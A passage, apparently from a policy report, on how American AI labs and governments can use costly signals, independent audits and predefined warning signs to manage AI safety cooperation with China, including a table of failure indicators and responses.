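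Costly signals can also help the US decide whether to make a larger offer. Suppose the estimated chance that China would reciprocate the unprotected halt is 40%, below the 60% needed to justify offering it. The US first asks China for something smaller that a sincere government would certainly do. If an insincere government would also do it half the time, seeing China do it raises the estimate only to 57%, which isn't enough. If an insincere government would do it only one time in five, the estimate rises to 77%, and the halt becomes worth offering.

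Beijing agreed to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, but a government might make that promise whether or not it intended to cooperate on AI safety. It would be stronger evidence of cooperation if Chinese labs shared the results of dangerous-capability tests before releasing an open-weight model, since this could delay a product or expose an embarrassing failure.

An American lab also has to show that its safety proposals aren't a way to hold back its competitors. The Chinese broadcaster's other condition was that the US first prove its rules work on its own companies, and the broadcaster singled out Anthropic for outside audits. The Center for American Progress thinks this is closer than it sounds, partly because an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. A lab could lobby for an earlier date, or voluntarily publish the auditors' findings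 even when they hurt its business. Publishing the findings would be more convincing, because a large lab might welcome a legal requirement that burdened smaller rivals.

Such a signal can show only what the lab wants, not what the US government will do.

### Signs that a posture is failing

A lab should decide in advance what would make it change course. Otherwise, employees who have spent years on a dialogue will excuse a partner's silence, while colleagues who opposed it will treat every delay as proof of bad faith. The numbers in the table below are examples, and a lab could choose others, but it should write down its choices before the first meeting.

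Some of these signs suggest that the lab has been too trusting, and others suggest that it has been too hostile or too slow. Most also have an innocent explanation, which the lab should check before responding.

| Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation | Change to make |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese officials leave a message on the incident channel unanswered | The governments never agreed on what counts as an incident | Ask Washington to arrange regular test calls, and plan as if no warning will come |
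| China sends no technical staff to two meetings in a row | The agenda was mainly diplomatic | Propose an agenda that needs engineers, and move the lab's own engineers to academic exchanges if that fails |
| The lab sends three detailed incident reports and gets none back | The Chinese lab had no incidents or is waiting for permission | Keep sending short descriptions but leave out the technical details |
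| Chinese labs accept shared wording but nothing that costs them anything | The American offers were too small to deserve more | Make one medium-sized offer with a deadline, and stop increasing the offers if they ignore it |
| Beijing suspends talks over Taiwan or chips | The dispute has nothing to do with AI safety | Keep scientific contacts going and postpone larger offers |
| A partner in joint tests distills the lab's model | A reseller or another company was responsible | Show the partner the evidence privately, and suspend the joint tests if it has no good answer |
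| A Chinese lab matches an offer and the American lab has no next step | The lab is waiting for a US licence | Tell the Chinese lab about the delay and offer something that needs no licence |
| Chinese officials blame the lab's language for a refusal | They would have refused anyway | Drop any claim the lab can't support, then repeat the offer |
| The lab delays a security upgrade to avoid upsetting the talks | The upgrade wasn't ready | Finish it before sharing anything else |
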